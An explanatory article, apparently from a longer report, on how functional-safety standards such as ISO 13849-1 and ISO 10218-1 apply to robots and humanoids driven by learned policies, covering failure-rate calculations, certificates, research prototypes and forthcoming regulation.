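ISO 13849-1, a standard for machine control systems, grades each safety function with a performance level (PL) from a to e, where e is the most reliable. The level depends mainly on how often the function would fail dangerously. A relay fails dangerously if it sticks and can no longer cut the power, but not if it opens without reason and stops the arm.

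Engineers calculate the failure rate from data on how long each part lasts. They also consider whether a second part takes over if the first fails, how many faults the system detects by itself, and whether a single cause could disable both parts.

*Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* illustrates the calculation with a Siemens emergency stop for conventional machines. Detecting the button press contributes 0.9 dangerous failures per billion hours, the safety controller 5.0, and the two switches that cut the power 1.45. The total is about 7.4 per billion hours, or one failure in 136 million hours, which qualifies as PL e. If one switch sticks, the other still cuts the power, and the system detects the fault.

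Sonair's *EC Type-Examination Certificate* (2026) shows what a successful assessment produces. It covers an ultrasonic sensor with one safety function, which is to detect people, body parts or hazardous objects in a protective zone and put the machine into a safe state. The certificate specifies performance level d (PL d) and lists separate capabilities for random faults, such as a failed component, and systematic faults, such as a programming error.

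A certificate for a whole arm works in a similar way. The TÜV certificate for the Yu 5 arm from Agile Robots lists functions such as limits on motor torque, power and force at the hand, and rates them PL d. It doesn't cover what a customer's software tells the arm to do within those limits.

### The level each robot needs

In *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026) compare the 2011 and 2025 editions of ISO 10218-1, the part of the industrial robot standard written for manufacturers. The older edition generally required PL d for every robot. The new one has two classes:

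| | Class I | Class II |
|---|---|---|
| Moving mass of the arm | up to 10 kg | any robot that exceeds a Class I limit |
| Maximum force | up to 50 N | |
| Maximum speed | 250 mm/s | |
| Required level | PL b or SIL 1 | PL d and SIL 2 |

SIL (safety integrity level) is a similar scale from another set of standards. Most arms that run VLAs are likely to be Class II, because 250 mm/s is slow for useful work. The arm in the separation example moves at four times that speed.

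The standard covers only industrial robots. It excludes medical robots, consumer products for the home and service robots that interact with the public, so it would not be enough on its own for the ArthroCut surgical system or a household robot. The 2025 edition replaces the term "collaborative robot" with "collaborative application". Hartmann and colleagues explain that safety depends on the whole application, not just the robot.

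### Three million hours

PL d requires fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. Suppose a manufacturer wanted to prove this by running the robot and waiting. If failures occur at a constant rate λ, the probability of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). For 95% confidence that the true rate is below λ, this probability must be no more than 5%, which gives

T = ln(20)/λ ≈ 3/λ

For λ = 1 per million hours, T is about 3 million hours. That is 342 years for one robot, or 125 days for a thousand robots running day and night. One dangerous failure during that time would raise the required time to about 4.7 million hours.

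| Level | Dangerous failures per hour must be below | Failure-free hours needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| PL a | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| PL b | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| PL c | 3 in 1 million | 1 million |
| PL d | 1 in 1 million | 3 million |
| PL e | 1 in 10 million | 30 million |

The experiments described so far are much smaller. Huang, Chang and colleagues ran 240 collision-free trials with a safety filter, which would total four hours if each took a minute.

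Companies have more experience than that, but still not enough. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reports that Agility Robotics has logged more than 65,000 hours with its humanoids at customers' sites. Even with no dangerous failures, that would support only a claim of fewer than about one per 22,000 hours, which is within PL a. Earlier models also had to work behind barriers, so those hours provide little evidence about how safe the robots are near people.

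Manufacturers of conventional safety equipment avoid such long tests by calculating the failure rate from component data. This works because components wear out or break in ways that engineers have measured many times.

A design error does not come from wear. If a programmer writes a plus sign instead of a minus sign, every robot with that program makes the same mistake whenever the same situation occurs. The failure rate in ISO 13849-1 therefore covers only hardware faults. For design faults, the standard sets requirements for the development process, such as a written specification, reviews, tests and controlled changes. A low calculated failure rate is not evidence that the program does the right thing.

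### Why a token policy fits badly

A VLA can output a token that moves the robot's hand into a person even when all the hardware is working perfectly. That mistake is a design fault, so the assessor would have to rely on the development process. This process normally lets an engineer trace each safety requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. But a VLA may have billions of weights, and no identifiable group of them implements "stay 20 cm away from people".

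Updates make certification harder. When a developer retrains the policy for a new gripper, the weights change, and earlier test results may no longer apply. With ordinary software, by contrast, an engineer can often show that a change affects only one function.

Policies that output continuous commands have the same problems. Simple binned tokens have one small advantage, because an assessor can confirm the largest step the policy can command, though not where the arm will end up.

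The usual solution is to leave the policy out of the certified part. In a technical report on AI and functional safety, ISO/IEC (2024) distinguishes between using AI inside a safety function and using a conventional safety function to protect people from equipment that AI controls. The second is the independent safety system described earlier. Its assessment remains valid after the developer retrains the policy, as long as the arm's speed, load and stopping time stay within the assessed limits.

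The policy still matters to the assessment of the whole installation because a stop doesn't prevent every injury, as the kettle example showed. If the policy triggers the scanner every few minutes, workers may also be tempted to disable it. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the 2025 edition requires manufacturers to consider such reasonably foreseeable misuse.

### Where each approach would fall

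The table shows what an assessor would have to examine if a manufacturer relied on each approach to protect people.

| Approach | What the safety function would include | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Training with a safety cost | The entire policy | No explicit rule to check |
| Token mask | Decoding software, detokenizer, position measurements, motion controller | The robot may not move as the token predicts |
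| CBF filter with a learned detector | Cameras, detector, filter, motion controller | The detector may miss a person |
| Safety-rated scanner with a stop | Scanner, safety controller, brakes or power switches | The robot must be able to stop safely |

The mask is a short program and easy to check, but a safety function has to include everything from the sensor to the motor. The mask runs before the detokenizer and the motion controller, so a fault in either could still cause a forbidden movement. It also usually runs on the same processor as the policy, with no second channel to take over if that processor fails. An operator could still use the mask outside the certified part to reduce the number of stops.

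A CBF filter is also a fairly short program, and if it only keeps the arm inside a fixed box, it could use safety-rated joint sensors. But a filter that protects people needs their positions as input. If a neural network supplies those positions, the safety function includes AI.

If people enter the robot's workspace ten times an hour, the detector would have to miss fewer than one entry in ten million to average less than one miss per million hours. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 30 million entries without a miss, and the test conditions would have to match the clothing, postures and lighting at the site.

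Certification of learned detectors has nevertheless begun. Invanta announced in *Safer industry thanks to AI* (2025) that its AI camera sensor, which stops a machine when it detects a person, had achieved SIL 1. By level alone, that would be enough for a Class I robot but not for a Class II robot. Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues at Germany's Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems wrote in *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments* (2026) that technical and legislative challenges still keep AI out of safety-critical environments. That claim is too sweeping given Invanta's certificate, though the obstacles are clearly greater at SIL 2.

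Assessors also have more guidance and precedent than before. In February, a test principle from the German accident insurers' association, DGUV (2026), took effect for camera systems that distinguish people from objects. In August, TÜV Rheinland (2026) announced its first certification under ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI safety in road vehicles. The certification covers the management processes at a development centre of the Chinese carmaker Dongfeng. Certifying a process provides useful evidence against design faults, but it doesn't certify any particular neural network.

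The scanner that triggers a stop is the easiest case to certify because its parts and their failure rates are well understood. Sonair, the sensor's maker, advises customers to keep the certified channel independent of AI perception in an interview in Machine Design's *Sonair Hits Robotics Milestone with First Certified 3D Ultrasonic Safety Sensor*. Sonair has a commercial interest in that advice, but the advice follows from how the standards work.

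### When cutting the power is dangerous

Even a certified scanner solves only part of the safety problem for a robot with legs. A robot arm that has braked usually stays safe without electricity or software, but a walking humanoid that loses power falls over, possibly onto someone nearby.

In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, Siemens researchers examined how far existing methods could go toward certifying a humanoid. They had a Unitree G1 carry a small cube between two stations in a space of 3 by 1.5 m. A conveyor closed off most of the sides, and a light curtain, which detects anyone who breaks its beams, guarded the open side.

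When someone breaks the beams, a safety controller sends a stop message over a wireless link with built-in error checks. A computer on the robot then tells the walking policy to halt and keep its balance. The researchers could use established methods to assess everything up to the message. They could not give a failure rate for the rest, because the robot's computer isn't safety-rated and nobody has established how often the walking policy fails.

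The last part of a conventional emergency stop is a pair of power switches. Their failure rate is one of the best understood in the system, and a humanoid has to replace them with a learned controller. Stopping harder doesn't necessarily help, because an abrupt halt can make the robot fall. If it is in the middle of a step, it has to put its foot down first.

The researchers found that the robot took 0.3 to 1.0 s to stop after receiving the message. They put the longest total delay at about 1.1 s, but this figure appears to include only the normal wireless delay of up to 39 ms. The system allows up to 192 ms before it treats the connection as lost. With that delay, the total would be almost 1.3 s, and a person walking at 1.6 m/s would cover about 25 cm more before the robot stopped.

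They also interrupted the connection in four different ways, three times each. The robot came to a stable standstill within 0.5 to 1.3 s in all 12 trials, but 12 trials without a fall are still compatible with a true fall rate of up to 22%. The researchers present the work as a feasibility study and do not claim a certified level for the complete robot. The study also concerns the policy that keeps the robot upright, which has to be part of the safety function. A VLA that chose the robot's tasks and hand movements could stay outside it.

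One way to reduce the problem is to move the robot into a position that is stable without power. Claims Journal reports that Agility's new Digit 5, which the company designed to work near people without barriers, can stop or sit down when someone comes close. A seated robot may no longer need to balance, but it still has to balance while sitting down.

### A prototype that aims at PL d

*LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the harder problem of putting a neural network inside the safety function. The prototype is meant to meet PL d with Category 3, which requires that no single fault can disable the safety function. It uses two identical low-cost computers. Each processes camera images, detects people and independently decides whether to slow or stop the robot. They also monitor each other's signals and power supply.

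In 10,000 processing cycles, the delay from camera to decision averaged 35 to 40 ms, depending on the scene, and never exceeded 58 ms. The researchers call this maximum the worst-case time. But at the average delay, 10,000 cycles take only about six minutes, so they could easily have missed a longer delay.

The researchers also introduced faults deliberately. The system detected a frozen AI processor in 2 ms and a drop in supply voltage in 38 ms. Restarting a computer after a serious fault took about 40 seconds, while the other computer kept protecting the workspace. A sensor fault took two seconds to detect because the researchers chose a long threshold to avoid false alarms. A walking person covers 3.2 m in that time, so safety would depend on the other computer's sensor.

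The second computer protects against hardware failure, but if both computers run the same network, they will miss the same people. The paper gives no figures for how often the network misses people.

The distance rule has a similar problem. During development, a large language model helped turn ISO 13849-1 into this formula:

d ≥ v_max · T_stop + 1.5 · d_brake

Here v_max is the greatest speed at which the person and robot approach each other, T_stop is the delay before braking, and d_brake is the robot's braking distance. The formula leaves out the distance the person covers while the robot brakes. In the separation example, the robot moves at 1 m/s, the person moves at 1.6 m/s, and the robot takes 0.3 s and 0.15 m to brake. With a delay of 58 ms, the formula gives 2.6 × 0.058 + 1.5 × 0.15, or about 0.38 m. But the person covers 0.48 m during braking alone, and the full calculation gives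 0.78 m. A robot that began to stop at 0.38 m could still be moving when the person reached it.

The second computer wouldn't help because it would apply the same formula as the first. The researchers do say that engineers need to verify the language model's output. A certification process requires reviews to find such errors.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues say they do not claim full certification, although their paper's full title includes the words "ISO-Compliant". A design that aims at PL d has the structure that level requires, but a certificate also requires an assessor to check the failure-rate calculation, the development process and the finished product.

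### Certificates for robots that use AI

Several advanced robots have certificates. In September 2026, TÜV Rheinland awarded the AGIBOT A3 Ultra humanoid certificates for electrical, mechanical and functional safety, according to China Money Network's *TÜV Rheinland Certifies Multiple Robot Products at IFA 2026* (2026). Robotics and Automation News (2025) reported that Mornine, a humanoid from the Chinese company AiMOGA, has certificates covering mechanical, electrical and functional safety, radio equipment and cybersecurity. AiMOGA calls Mornine the first humanoid certified in "both hardware and software" under EU rules. TÜV Rheinland has also issued a machinery certificate for RockyOne, a mobile robot with "intelligent planning" that unloads trailers.

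None of these descriptions shows that an assessor approved the movements a learned policy chooses. A functional-safety certificate might, for example, cover an emergency stop but not how the robot picks up a cup. To interpret such an announcement, a buyer needs to know which safety functions the certificate names, at what level, and whether the learned policy is part of any of them.

Some companies are preparing for certification. 智东西's *英伟达发布首个全栈物理AI安全系统，Agility率先上车* (2026) describes a robot safety system that Nvidia launched in June, with Agility as the first customer. The system combines computers, software and an accredited inspection lab, which helps companies prepare for assessment by organisations such as TÜV Rheinland but doesn't replace certification.

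### Standards and laws in preparation

ISO 25785-1, the standard most needed for humanoids, is still a draft. It will set safety requirements for industrial mobile robots that must actively balance, whether on legs or wheels. In mid-2026, ISO listed it as a committee draft under consultation, an early stage with more votes to come before publication. It will cover only workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, and a second part will cover complete installations. A parallel European project began in January 2026, according to DIN's *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability*.

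ISO and IEC are developing TS 22440, a series of technical specifications for AI in safety functions. According to BSI, the British standards body, the series covers both AI within a safety function and conventional safety functions that protect people from an AI system. Comments on the draft of Part 3, which contains examples, closed in April 2026, according to ISO/IEC. Another committee draft, ISO 26264-1, sets requirements for the data used to train and test humanoids. It could eventually give assessors a clearer basis for judging how a developer built a policy.

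The EU's Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces the directive under which Sonair received its certificate. It requires an independent body to assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". This could affect a learned person detector inside a safety function, but not a VLA that stays outside it. The wording leaves room for dispute over whether a network that stops learning before it is sold counts as self-evolving. The regulation also prohibits self-evolving control systems from making a machine act beyond its defined task and movement space. An independent limit on the robot's measured position would be one way to keep it within the movement space.

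The EU's AI Act has separate duties for high-risk systems. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028, as *The National Law Review* reported that month.

China is planning rules specifically for humanoids. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) describes a draft guideline from August that calls for at least 100 key standards by 2028, in areas including testing and safety. *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (周 and 张, 2026) reports that on 2 December the industry ministry announced a consultation on plans for mandatory national standards, including one each for electrical safety, mechanical safety and ethical design. The ethical design standard would require, among other things, that users actively confirm before a robot makes intimate physical contact. The consultation runs from 3 to 9 December and concerns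 whether to start these projects, so manufacturers don't yet have final requirements to design for.
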